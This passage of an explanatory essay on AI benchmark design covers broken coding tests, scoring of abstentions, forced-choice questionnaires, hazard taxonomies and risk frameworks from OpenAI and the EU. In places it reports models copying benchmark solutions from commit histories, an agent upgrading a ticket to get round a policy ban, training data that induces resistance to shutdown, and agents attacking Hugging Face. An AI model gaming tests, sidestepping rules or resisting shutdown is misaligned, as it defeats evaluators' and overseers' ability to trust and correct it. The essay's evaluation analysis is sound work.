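OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had AI agents examine these tasks, with a researcher checking the agents' findings, and separately had five software engineers examine each task.

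Overly strict tests, prompts that omit requirements and misleading prompts can all cause valid work to fail. Low-coverage tests have the opposite effect from the faults in SWE-bench Verified, because they check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The table separates the two effects. The last row was calculated by subtraction from OpenAI's figures and is approximate because the engineers often found several defects in one task.

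| Share of the 731 tasks | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | 27.4% (200 tasks) | 34.1% (249 tasks) |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Other defects, mostly able to fail valid work | 23.3% | 24.7% |

By this estimate, about a quarter of the tasks have tests that can reject valid solutions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post based on its author's audit of the entire set, similarly classes 15 to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable because they are ambiguous or their tests are too narrow.

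However, "unsolvable" is too strong a word for many of them. The best pass rate OpenAI reports is 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failed tasks, while the last row of the table corresponds to 170 to 180 defective tasks. The top model must therefore have passed at least 26 of the defective tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, or it may have had access to existing solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

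OpenAI conducted the audit itself, and it has an interest in which benchmarks the industry uses to compare its models with others. Both of the audit's reviews started from the same 286 flagged tasks, so neither could find faults in tasks the filter had not flagged. The LessWrong audit gives some independent support for the part of the estimate about rejected solutions, but it does not cover the low-coverage tests.

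### Remedies and their costs

Grading the result instead of the method would fix some of these tests. For pyreverse, a test could run the tool and look for the right type in the diagram, whatever the function is called. Grading the result would not have helped in the airline case, where the grader already ignored the steps but accepted only one end state.

The telecom tasks in τ²-bench use a looser check, such as whether the customer's phone has service at the end. This accepts any route to a working phone, including one that makes a change the customer didn't want. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of business tasks that tries to catch unwanted changes as well. For each task, it lists the expected changes, the forbidden side effects and the policy constraints. Such lists take longer to write, and someone would still have to decide beforehand whether a cabin upgrade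 is allowed. The end state also may not be enough to judge by. If an agent upgrades a customer, changes the flight and downgrades the ticket again, the booking may look much as it would after a direct breach of the policy. A grader would need to examine the steps to tell the two apart.

Human reviewers can recognise a correct solution that the key lacks, but they are expensive. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems takes at least 828 expert reviews, and having five review each of 286 takes 1,430. Reviewers also miss things. Three experts examined each of 1,699 problems to produce SWE-bench Verified, which still contained the faulty problems.

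Reviewing only failures also biases the results, because it can raise scores but never lower them. A fair review includes a sample of passes and treats every model alike. Anthropic found that the original grading instructions for BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, marked some correct answers as wrong. It applied its revised instructions to GPT-5's saved answers as well as its own models' answers, and GPT-5's score rose from 70.12% to 72.89%.

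The grader could also leave a mark open. In some of its BrowseComp-Plus tests, Anthropic had the judge model choose between "match", "no match" and "uncertain". A "disputed" mark in τ²-bench would have kept the upgrade separate from plain breaches of policy. Open marks would make the score less precise. If five of the 50 airline tasks were in dispute, the score would be a range ten percentage points wide. Developers would also have a reason to dispute every failure, so somebody independent would need to rule on the claims.

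Benchmark owners can also correct the tasks and reissue them. *SABER* (2025) found that annotation errors and underspecified tasks were lowering scores on τ-bench, and released a corrected set called τ-Bench Verified. HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks, so each task is worth 3.8 points instead of 2 and the score is noisier. Sierra has since included fixes from the community in τ³-bench, which systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench* dates to March 2026. Because the airline tasks now exist in several versions, anyone quoting an airline score has to say which version it comes from.

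The benchmark's owners also have to decide what the corrected task should reward. If they added the upgrade to the answer key, the task would test whether a model can find a permitted way to help. They could instead reword the policy so that refusal is clearly right, which would test whether the model obeys an explicit ban. Anthropic's experiment suggests that Opus 4.5 would pass that version.

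## Abstentions, refusals and "it depends" answers

A model can also respond to a question without answering it, by saying that it doesn't know, refusing, or replying that the answer depends on something the question left out. The answer key for the airline task called for a refusal, but most benchmarks have no separate mark for abstention (declining to answer) and count it as wrong.

### Why guessing pays

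Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this rule rewards models for confidently stating falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0. A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect

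*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

points from answering, and 0 from "I don't know". Since *p* is never negative, a guess never scores worse than an abstention, and it scores better if it has any chance of being right. On a question with four options, a random guess is worth a quarter of a point on average.

Two models might know the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. If the first abstains on the other 40 and the second guesses and gets 10 of them right, the second scores 70% and the first 60%, even though the second knows no more and has made 30 false statements.

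Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model score answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains falsehoods. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, more capable models will still make errors if they always answer, because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

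The arithmetic shows which policy scores best, but not how much of models' false confidence comes from benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes two ways a benchmark can matter. A benchmark influences which models get released, and it can influence training, but only if developers also use it as training data. A company could adopt a benchmark that rewards abstention and keep training its models with right-or-wrong rewards.

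### A penalty for wrong answers

The usual repair is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, the expected score from answering is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*). This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). An evaluator who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds some threshold *t* can therefore set

*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

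For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A model that is 90% sure gains 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. In the example above, the model that abstained keeps its 60 points, and the one that guessed falls to 70 − 3 × 30 = −20. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds.

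School exams have long used penalties for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to add such penalties to established benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

However, penalising wrong answers increases the effect of grader errors. When a grader wrongly fails a correct answer, the model's score drops by one point under right-or-wrong marking, but by four points if wrong answers lose three points. This affects coding benchmarks, where many tests reject valid fixes. If a quarter of the tests rejected valid fixes, a model that was 95% sure of its fix would have only a 71% chance of passing. At a threshold of 0.75, it should abstain even though the fix is very probably right.

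Evaluators also have to decide whether to tell the model about the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would state the confidence threshold in the instructions, since developers would otherwise disagree about how cautious a model should be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that search a set of documents before answering. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 0.8, but doesn't tell the products. Its score therefore shows how cautious each product is by default, which is what a buyer would experience, but a low score may only mean that the developer had a different threshold in mind.

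Stating the threshold helps only if models act on it, and the evidence that they do is weak. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers trained models by rewarding good decisions. In one, the trained model's decisions did not respond to the threshold in its prompt. In another, a single model trained to take the penalty into account responded only weakly to it, and separate models, each trained for one penalty, worked better. Kalai and colleagues had proposed that one model might be best at every threshold if the instructions stated the threshold. These results suggest that current training methods don't readily produce such a model.

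### What changes when benchmarks count abstentions

Some benchmarks report abstentions separately and leave readers to decide how heavily to penalise errors. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about people, places and other entities, and sorts each response as matching the entity's description, hallucinated or abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B have the same match rate. The abstention rates and penalised scores in the table are calculated from the published match and hallucination rates.

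| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Hallucinated | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 8.8 | −19.9 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −51.2 | −137.2 |

The two models appear equally knowledgeable, but Gemma makes nearly twice as many false statements, so any penalty for false statements puts Llama ahead. With a penalty of 3, however, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat them both. A penalised score can thus favour a useless model. Some real models already decline about half of the benchmark's questions (55.93% for GPT-oss-20B, 49.67% for GPT-5-Mini and 49.40% for Claude Sonnet 4). Publishing all three rates avoids this problem because readers can see how often a model was useful.

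*AgentAbstain* (2026) penalises excessive caution in agents with a score called Paired Accuracy, which multiplies an agent's result on a task where it should act by its result on one where it should hold back. An agent that never acts therefore scores zero, as does one that always acts.

The benchmark's judge model accepts an abstention if the agent says that it won't proceed, asks a question or points out the problem. But in 17.8% of the runs where abstaining was correct, the agent took none of the critical actions and gave no explanation. These runs count as failures in the headline score because the agent's silence leaves the user with nothing to act on.

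*AgentAbstain* tested how much it matters to mark silence as a failure by rescoring all 17 models. Giving silence half credit barely changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). Full credit lowered the correlation to 0.809, and Kimi K2.5, which was silent in 37.6% of such runs, gained 24.1 percentage points. Marking silence as a failure makes sense for a product, because a customer needs to know that the agent has stopped. In a safety test that measures only whether the agent did harm, silence should pass, which would noticeably change the ranking.

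### Questionnaires without a neutral answer

A factual question usually has a right answer, which a model that abstains has failed to give. On political questions, however, the developer may want the model to decline to take a side. Many studies have nevertheless measured models' politics with questionnaires that offer no way to decline.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) was an early demonstration of how much the handling of such answers matters. It examined the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents to rate 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

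Röttger and colleagues first gave ten models a questionnaire's statements and answer options without telling them to choose one. Four of the models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant gave one only 75.8% of the time. The team then read 100 of the invalid responses, which the questionnaire does not sort any further. In 95 of them the model emphasised that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it set out arguments for both sides. Only 6 were refusals to answer.

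Next, the team tried four ways of forcing a choice, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. The results depended heavily on the model. The GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers with any of the prompts, while the Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but not with prompts that included threats. Forced-choice results therefore exist only for models that comply with the particular prompt, so a comparison between models leaves out those that stay neutral most consistently.

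The models that did comply gave unstable answers. Röttger and colleagues asked about each statement in ten equivalent wordings, such as asking for the model's "view" or its "thoughts". GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B to 14. The team also asked both models to write texts such as a blog post about each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in its own prose. Mistral 7B did the same on 23.

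Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This one-way shift suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees, whatever the statement is about. The writing prompts still asked for a clear stance, so the 19 and 23 reversals show the effect of the format, not of permission to stay neutral. The first experiment is better evidence on neutrality because it shows that most of these models would not have taken a side unless pressed.

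These models are now old, and Röttger and colleagues thought that later ones might be more stable. Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that fixed choices don't capture the full range of a model's views, but defends the test as a consistent and practical basis for large-scale comparison. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues' own results partly support this, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral stayed in the test's left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings. But their positions within it moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. The test can therefore reasonably support claims about a model's general leaning when forced to choose, but not about its exact position. If the questionnaires all force a choice, agreement between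 them also doesn't show what a model would say unprompted.

An alternative is to let the model write freely and have a grader sort the text as "agree", "disagree" or "neither". This worked well in Röttger and colleagues' writing experiment. Two human readers differed on only 5 of 200 texts, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs in at least 99% of cases. Finer categories were harder to apply. When the readers sorted the invalid questionnaire responses into refusals, arguments for one side, arguments for both sides and none of these, they differed on 18 of 100, and in 10 of those cases only one reader labelled the response a refusal. A single "neither" category is reliable, but it mixes refusals with balanced answers, which affect users differently.

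Even when an evaluation lets a model answer "it depends", the scoring may not distinguish that answer from others. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured, among other things, whether training had made a model favour academic careers over industry. Its rubric gives 1 for a clear preference for academia, 0.5 for a qualified one and 0.2 for a faint one. A balanced answer and a firm recommendation of industry both get 0. This suits the paper's aim of finding training data that pushes a model towards the behaviour, but a model that moved from always recommending industry to saying "it depends" would appear not to have changed.

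### When more than one label is reasonable

Graders, like models answering questionnaires, can lack an "it depends" option. Someone asked whether a comment is toxic may think the answer depends on who is speaking and to whom, but the form offers only "yes" and "no". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when the rating criteria allow more than one valid interpretation, so that a rater could defend more than one label.

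The standard way to choose a judge model is to have several people rate each item, combine their ratings into one label that is treated as correct, and pick the model that agrees with those labels most often. If people and models settle doubtful cases differently, the agreement rate partly reflects that difference.

An invented example shows how the method can select the wrong judge. Out of 100 comments, human raters find 40 clearly harmless and 20 clearly toxic, and consider both labels reasonable for the remaining 40. When they have to choose one label for these doubtful comments, they pick "not toxic". Judge A agrees with the raters on which comments are clearly harmless, clearly toxic or doubtful, but labels the doubtful ones "toxic" when it has to choose. Judge B misses half of the clearly toxic comments and rates every doubtful comment clearly harmless.

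| Agreement with the human raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Each picks one label | 60% | 90% |
| Each marks every reasonable label | 100% | 50% |

An evaluator who used single labels would choose Judge B. But Judge A would be better for catching every comment that a reasonable person might find toxic, because it would find all 60 and B would find only 10.

Guerdan and colleagues distinguish forced choice, in which a rater picks one label, from response sets, in which a rater selects every label they consider reasonable. Two labels allow three possible sets, and the three labels "win", "tie" and "lose" allow seven, so a forced choice loses information about doubtful items. For a yes-or-no question, an evaluator can keep this information by adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

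The team compared judge models selected by the two methods on 11 real rating tasks, using nine commercial models. In the worst case, the judge selected with forced-choice ratings performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets, though evaluators should usually expect a smaller gap. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, found a gap of 34% with five models and one dataset of online comments, so the problem persisted in the broader study.

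The early version also makes clear that the method treats people's response sets, free of careless errors, as the truth a judge model should recover. This standard is sensible if disagreement about toxicity is legitimate, but less suitable if a company's detailed policy either allows or prohibits each comment. In that case, a rater who marks both labels may not have applied the policy, and a clearer rubric would help more than another option.

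Collecting response sets takes more effort from raters. Most existing datasets contain only one label per rater for each item, which doesn't show whether the rater found the item doubtful. Evaluators could collect response sets for a sample of items to learn how raters tend to settle doubtful cases, then use that to interpret the labels on the remaining items.

### "None of the above" as an easy way out

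The main objection to options such as "unknown", "maybe" and "none of the above" is that graders and models will choose them to avoid difficult decisions. Some evidence supports this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites one study in which adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention, and another in which an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama-3-8B answer far fewer questions. Training can make the problem worse, since a model rewarded for abstaining may learn to abstain every time. Anthropic advises letting a judge model return "Unknown", which carries the same risk of overuse.

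Ye and colleagues produced 6,575 small training datasets that each make a model behave in a way the data don't obviously suggest. One consists of ordinary questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. To measure how surprising each effect was, the team used three versions of GPT-5.6 as auditors. Each auditor read a dataset and chose which of eight behaviours it would cause, and the surprise score was the share of auditors that chose wrongly. The team left out a "none of the above" option because auditors had picked it too often in an early experiment, though the paper doesn't give the rate.

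Removing the "none" option was reasonable because it could never be correct. The team had already confirmed that training on each dataset raised the behaviour, and had told the auditors so in the prompt. An auditor with a weak but correct suspicion could have hidden it by answering "none", and would then have scored the same as an auditor with no idea. Still, frequent use of the option does not prove that the auditors were avoiding work. Ye and colleagues had searched for data whose effects were hard to see, so auditors may have answered "none" because they saw nothing.

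The auditors also had to name exactly one behaviour, even when a dataset produced several. The team later took 540 datasets from an extended collection with 18 behaviours and again trained a model on each. Of the datasets that again produced their intended behaviour, 96% also produced at least one other. An auditor who had named one of these other behaviours would have been right about the data but marked wrong. The team therefore rescored the auditors' choices, along with those of 21 machine-learning researchers in a separate test on 64 datasets.

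| | Only the intended behaviour counts | Any behaviour the data caused counts |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets that all three auditors got wrong | 44% | 28% |
| Researchers' accuracy (chance level) | 20.8% (12.5%) | 62.5% (49.6%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on the researchers' datasets (chance level) | 57% (12.5%) | 86% (49.4%) |

The single label made the datasets seem more surprising than they were. Accuracy rose when several answers counted as correct, but random guessing also does much better under that rule. The researchers were 8 points above chance when only one answer counted and 13 points above when several did, a difference well within the uncertainty of the study. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from one answer, resistance to being shut down, which two thirds of those datasets cause. In the larger sample, 28% of the auditors' wrong choices named a real effect. This fell to 9%, no better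 than chance, when the team stopped giving credit for the two most common effects. So in most cases, the auditors had not noticed a second effect that the marking rule kept them from reporting.

Restoring "none of the above" would not have fixed this, because an auditor who saw two effects would still have had to leave one out. Response sets would have allowed both. The team's open-ended test came close to this by letting an auditor list up to four effects in its own words or report no notable change. A judge model then compared the list with what the trained model did. Accepting other real effects changed the open-ended scores less, lowering average surprise from 0.65 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

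Whether to offer an extra option such as "maybe" therefore depends mainly on whether that option can be correct. On a toxicity question where both labels are often reasonable, leaving it out creates false certainty. If the option can never be correct, it mostly replaces guesses that would have been informative. If it is sometimes correct, evaluators can discourage its overuse by including items where it is right and items where it is wrong, as *AgentAbstain* does with its pairs of tasks.

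A test in which abstaining is always right has the opposite weakness, because a model that abstains on everything gets a perfect result. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and lets the model abstain for 0 points. The scoring stated in the prompt still offers 4 points for a correct answer and deducts 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. A model that believed the prompt should answer whenever its confidence in an option exceeded 11%, 20% or 33% respectively, so abstaining is good evidence that it doubts all the options. Its results on ordinary questions are also needed, to check that it doesn't simply abstain on everything.

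Ye and colleagues would have needed datasets with no side effects to make "none" a fair option. These may be hard to find, because even training on ordinary data raised some of the behaviours above their starting rates. An evaluator could instead force a choice and also ask how confident the person or model is. The researchers in the study rated each choice from "Guessing randomly" to "Highly confident", and their accuracy rose with their confidence. An evaluator could treat the lowest ratings much like "none of the above" while still recording the guesses.

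## Fixed lists of hazards and risks, and their "other" entry

When a judge picks "none of the above", the choice affects one item. An "other" entry in a list of hazards can also show that the list is incomplete, if somebody reads what ends up there. Companies use hazard lists to filter chatbot conversations, and AI developers and the European Union have drawn up lists of the large-scale risks a new model might pose.

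### Hazard lists for safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe. It usually also assigns unsafe text to a hazard category from a taxonomy (a fixed list of categories), so that the software can show the user why it blocked the request. Meta's Llama Guard does this, and AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots against a similar list.

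*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, compares several such classifiers, including OpenAI's moderation service. The OpenAI taxonomy used in the paper has eight entries covering sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, with separate entries for some graver forms. It has no entry for malware or fraud. On prompts labelled under that taxonomy, the service had an F1 score of 0.789. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, with a maximum of 1.) On WildGuardTest, which includes prompts about phishing and malware, its score was 0.121.

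The missing entries are probably only part of the reason, since the WildGuard data also contain prompts written to evade filters. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.788 and 0.768 on the same two sets, so a classifier with a fixed list doesn't necessarily fail on unfamiliar text.

Nvidia's own taxonomy, Aegis 2.0, has 12 core hazards and an "Other" entry. A team of 12 annotators labelled the conversations, with at least three labels for each. If a text was harmful but matched none of the core hazards, the annotator chose "Other". They then either picked from a set of further categories that were not yet in the taxonomy or described the hazard in their own words, with an explanation. The researchers later sorted these answers into nine new categories:

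- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- political content, misinformation and conspiracy
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

Ghosh and colleagues present this as the discovery of new hazards, which somewhat overstates it. The annotators received suggested categories and a page of examples of what "Other" might contain, so it is unclear how many of the nine categories they thought of themselves. The researchers also describe the new categories as sparse, meaning few texts fall into them.

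A second label, "Needs Caution", was for texts that an annotator could not confidently call safe or unsafe. Aegis 2.0 thus separates harm of an unlisted kind from doubt about whether there is any harm, which a single "other" label would have combined. But when the team trained its classifier, it counted every text with "Needs Caution" as its majority label as safe. This applied to 3,840 of the 29,048 conversations and prompts labelled by people. Under that rule, 52% of the labelled texts are unsafe, compared with 65% if the doubtful ones are counted as unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the rule to suit the product, since a gaming assistant can tolerate more dark humour than an office tool, but they left testing the stricter rule to later work.

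They also tested whether the nine new names made the classifier better at telling safe text from unsafe text. They trained two versions on the same texts with the same safe or unsafe labels. The first version's list had only the core hazards and "Other", and the second's also had the nine new names. The longer list raised the average F1 over four tests from 0.787 to 0.803. Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence for letting annotators write free text. However, the advantage disappeared when they added 5,200 examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests to the training data. The short list then scored 0.813 and the long one 0.808. The new names are still useful because a company can tell a user "malware" instead of "other", but the evidence that they improve detection is weak.

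An operator can also add a category after training by writing a definition into the classifier's instructions, but only for a hazard that someone has already identified. The Nvidia team tried this with financial, legal and medical advice and with requests for explicit images. The classifier's F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and rose to between 0.75 and 0.94 when it was also trained to keep conversations on a permitted topic. The advice categories may have been easier because "unauthorised advice" was already one of the nine.

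### What an "other" entry keeps and what it hides

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied residual categories before anyone used them to sort chatbot conversations. Their book *Sorting Things Out* (1999) examines, among other systems, the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors use to record causes of death. Such lists are never complete, so they need entries such as "not elsewhere classified".

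Bowker and Star argue that a residual category keeps uncertainty visible. A doctor who is unsure why a patient died can use it instead of naming a precise disease, which a statistician would later read as a firm finding. But a doctor in a hurry can also use it to avoid thinking, much as Ye and colleagues feared their auditors would use "none of the above". Bowker and Star's later article *Enacting Silence* (2007) discusses people who are themselves placed in residual categories, and how little an information system can then convey about them.

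Cases filed under "other" may have nothing in common except that they fit nowhere else. In Aegis 2.0, "Other" at first included both malware and copyright infringement, which call for different responses. The number of cases under "other" can also stay the same while the kinds of cases change. Suppose a company files 40 of 1,000 conversations under "other" in each of two months. In the first month, 35 concern copyright and 5 concern malware. In the second, 5 concern copyright and 35 concern malware. Malware cases have increased sevenfold, but the monthly report shows "other" at 4% both times.

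Nvidia could separate the cases without rereading every conversation because its annotators had written down what they saw. Sorting the notes still took judgement, and some of the resulting categories are nearly as vague as "other". "Immoral or unethical content" could hold almost anything. Other categories overlap, since malware and fraud are usually illegal activities too.

### Finding and naming new classes automatically

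Software can do some of this sorting. An ordinary classifier assigns every text to one of the classes it learned in training, while an open-set classifier can also reject a text as belonging to no known class. In open-set learning and discovery, the system must also group the rejected texts, name each group, and recognise new members of it afterwards.

*MOSLD-Bench* (Costache, Dragomir and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 960,438 texts in 12 languages, most of them news articles sorted by topic. In each language, a classifier first learns four topics from labelled examples. It then goes through three test stages, each adding two to four topics it has never seen, for a final total of 10 to 14.

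Their method starts by giving each text a score *h* for every known topic, where a higher score means a better match. It combines the scores into a quantity called energy:

*E* = −log(e^*h*₁ + e^*h*₂ + … + e^*h*ₙ).

A text with scores of 8, 1, 0 and 0 for the four known topics has an energy of about −8.0. A text with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1 matches none of the topics well and has a higher energy, about −2.7. The method treats the 15% of texts with the highest energy as outliers.

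Next, it groups the outliers by similarity, trying between two and eight groups and keeping the number that separates them best. It names each group with ten words that are common in that group and rare in the others. Finally, it keeps the 40% of texts in each group closest to those keywords and retrains the classifier on them as examples of a new topic.

The table gives average accuracy across the 12 languages, calculated from the published results for the simpler of the team's two versions. The "frozen" classifier learns the four original topics and never changes.

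| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original topics, frozen classifier | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Original topics, discovery method | 91% | 88% | 87% |
| New topics, frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New topics, discovery method | 37% | 32% | 21% |

Even in the first stage, the method correctly classified an average of 91% of texts on familiar topics but only 37% of those on new ones. By the third stage, the gap had grown to 66 percentage points. Results also varied widely between languages, with first-stage accuracy on new topics at 86% in French and 0.2% in Romanian. Learning new topics also reduced accuracy on the old ones somewhat. In Turkish, the frozen classifier was more accurate overall than the method at every stage, although it got every new topic wrong.

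Part of the difficulty comes from the fixed 15% cut-off. In the first English stage, three of the seven topics are new and make up about 43% of the texts, so the software can catch at most about a third of the new texts before retraining. For an evaluator looking for unlisted AI behaviour, the software would more often flag too many outputs, because it would flag 15% even if none showed anything new. If 1% of a model's outputs showed something new, at least 14 of every 15 flagged outputs would be ordinary.

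Costache and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on the task in French and Turkish, without telling it the new topics. It was less accurate overall than their much smaller models, scoring 71% against their 89% in French and 45% against their 51% in Turkish. In Turkish, it immediately proposed nearly all the original topic names. The team suspects that it drew on knowledge from its training instead of discovering the topics in the texts. Similarly, an evaluator who asked a language model to name new kinds of misbehaviour might get back the kinds that researchers have already written about.

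News topics are also a fairly easy test, because articles about sport use different words from articles about the economy. By contrast, an agent that upgrades a ticket to get round a ban on changes uses much the same words as one making an ordinary booking. Costache and colleagues could score the groups only because they already knew the true topics, and no such labels exist for behaviour that is new to everyone.

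### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

AI companies' lists of severe risks work differently because most of the harms on them haven't happened. For each danger it names, a company sets capability thresholds and promises certain safeguards if a model crosses them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had four tracked risk categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if it scored "high" or below. The framework also committed OpenAI to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk that it had not yet listed. A newly found risk would still have needed its own category before OpenAI could score a model on it.

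OpenAI replaced this version in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* now divides risks into tracked categories and research categories. The tracked categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk is tracked only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

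A newly discovered behaviour will often fail two of these conditions, plausibility and measurability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI requires an identified causal pathway to severe harm, and defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When a behaviour has just surprised its developers, they will rarely know how it could cause harm on that scale, and they will usually have no test to measure it. It is therefore likely to fail both criteria at first, however dangerous it later proves to be.

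The criteria have a reasonable purpose, since a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger anything, and tracking every conceivable danger would leave little attention for the worst ones. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

The research categories partly fill the gap. They include long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological risks, which OpenAI has marked for further work. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presents them as a way to keep pace with emerging capabilities. They resemble an "other" entry that has been partly sorted, but each is a named risk, so they don't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

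OpenAI's response to a risk depends heavily on whether the risk falls in a tracked category. In a tracked category, a model triggers a response when it reaches the "High" or "Critical" threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, explains that "High" biological or chemical capability brings security controls and, for models released outside the company, safeguards against misuse. Only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The commentary adds that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to "Critical" capabilities. Risks outside the tracked categories have no such thresholds, and OpenAI leaves less severe harms to its general safety work.

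OpenAI's tracked risk categories included persuasion in 2023 but not in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the 2025 revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its emphasis on threats such as autonomous replication, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, had concerns.

A related risk, harmful manipulation, has since returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The framework also covers loss of control, cyber offence and weapons risks. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the company now has two lists of severe risks.

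OpenAI was still using the older framework's thresholds in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face as a separate reason for strengthening the company's safeguards. The thresholds grade what a model can do, but such an incident also depends on what the model is inclined to do.

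### The EU Code of Practice

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

The text, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four "systemic risks" that every signatory must assess:

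- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other risks. They first list possible risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents and risks to public mental health and non-human welfare. Signatories must consider incidents and near misses, what they learn from monitoring models already on the market, and information from the EU's AI Office. They then examine each risk's nature and possible sources, and decide which risks count as systemic. To qualify, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

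Unlike OpenAI's five criteria, this procedure lets a company list a risk before anyone knows how to measure it. The Code calls for measurable capability tiers for each risk, but a company can use other criteria for a risk outside the four named ones if tiers are unsuitable.

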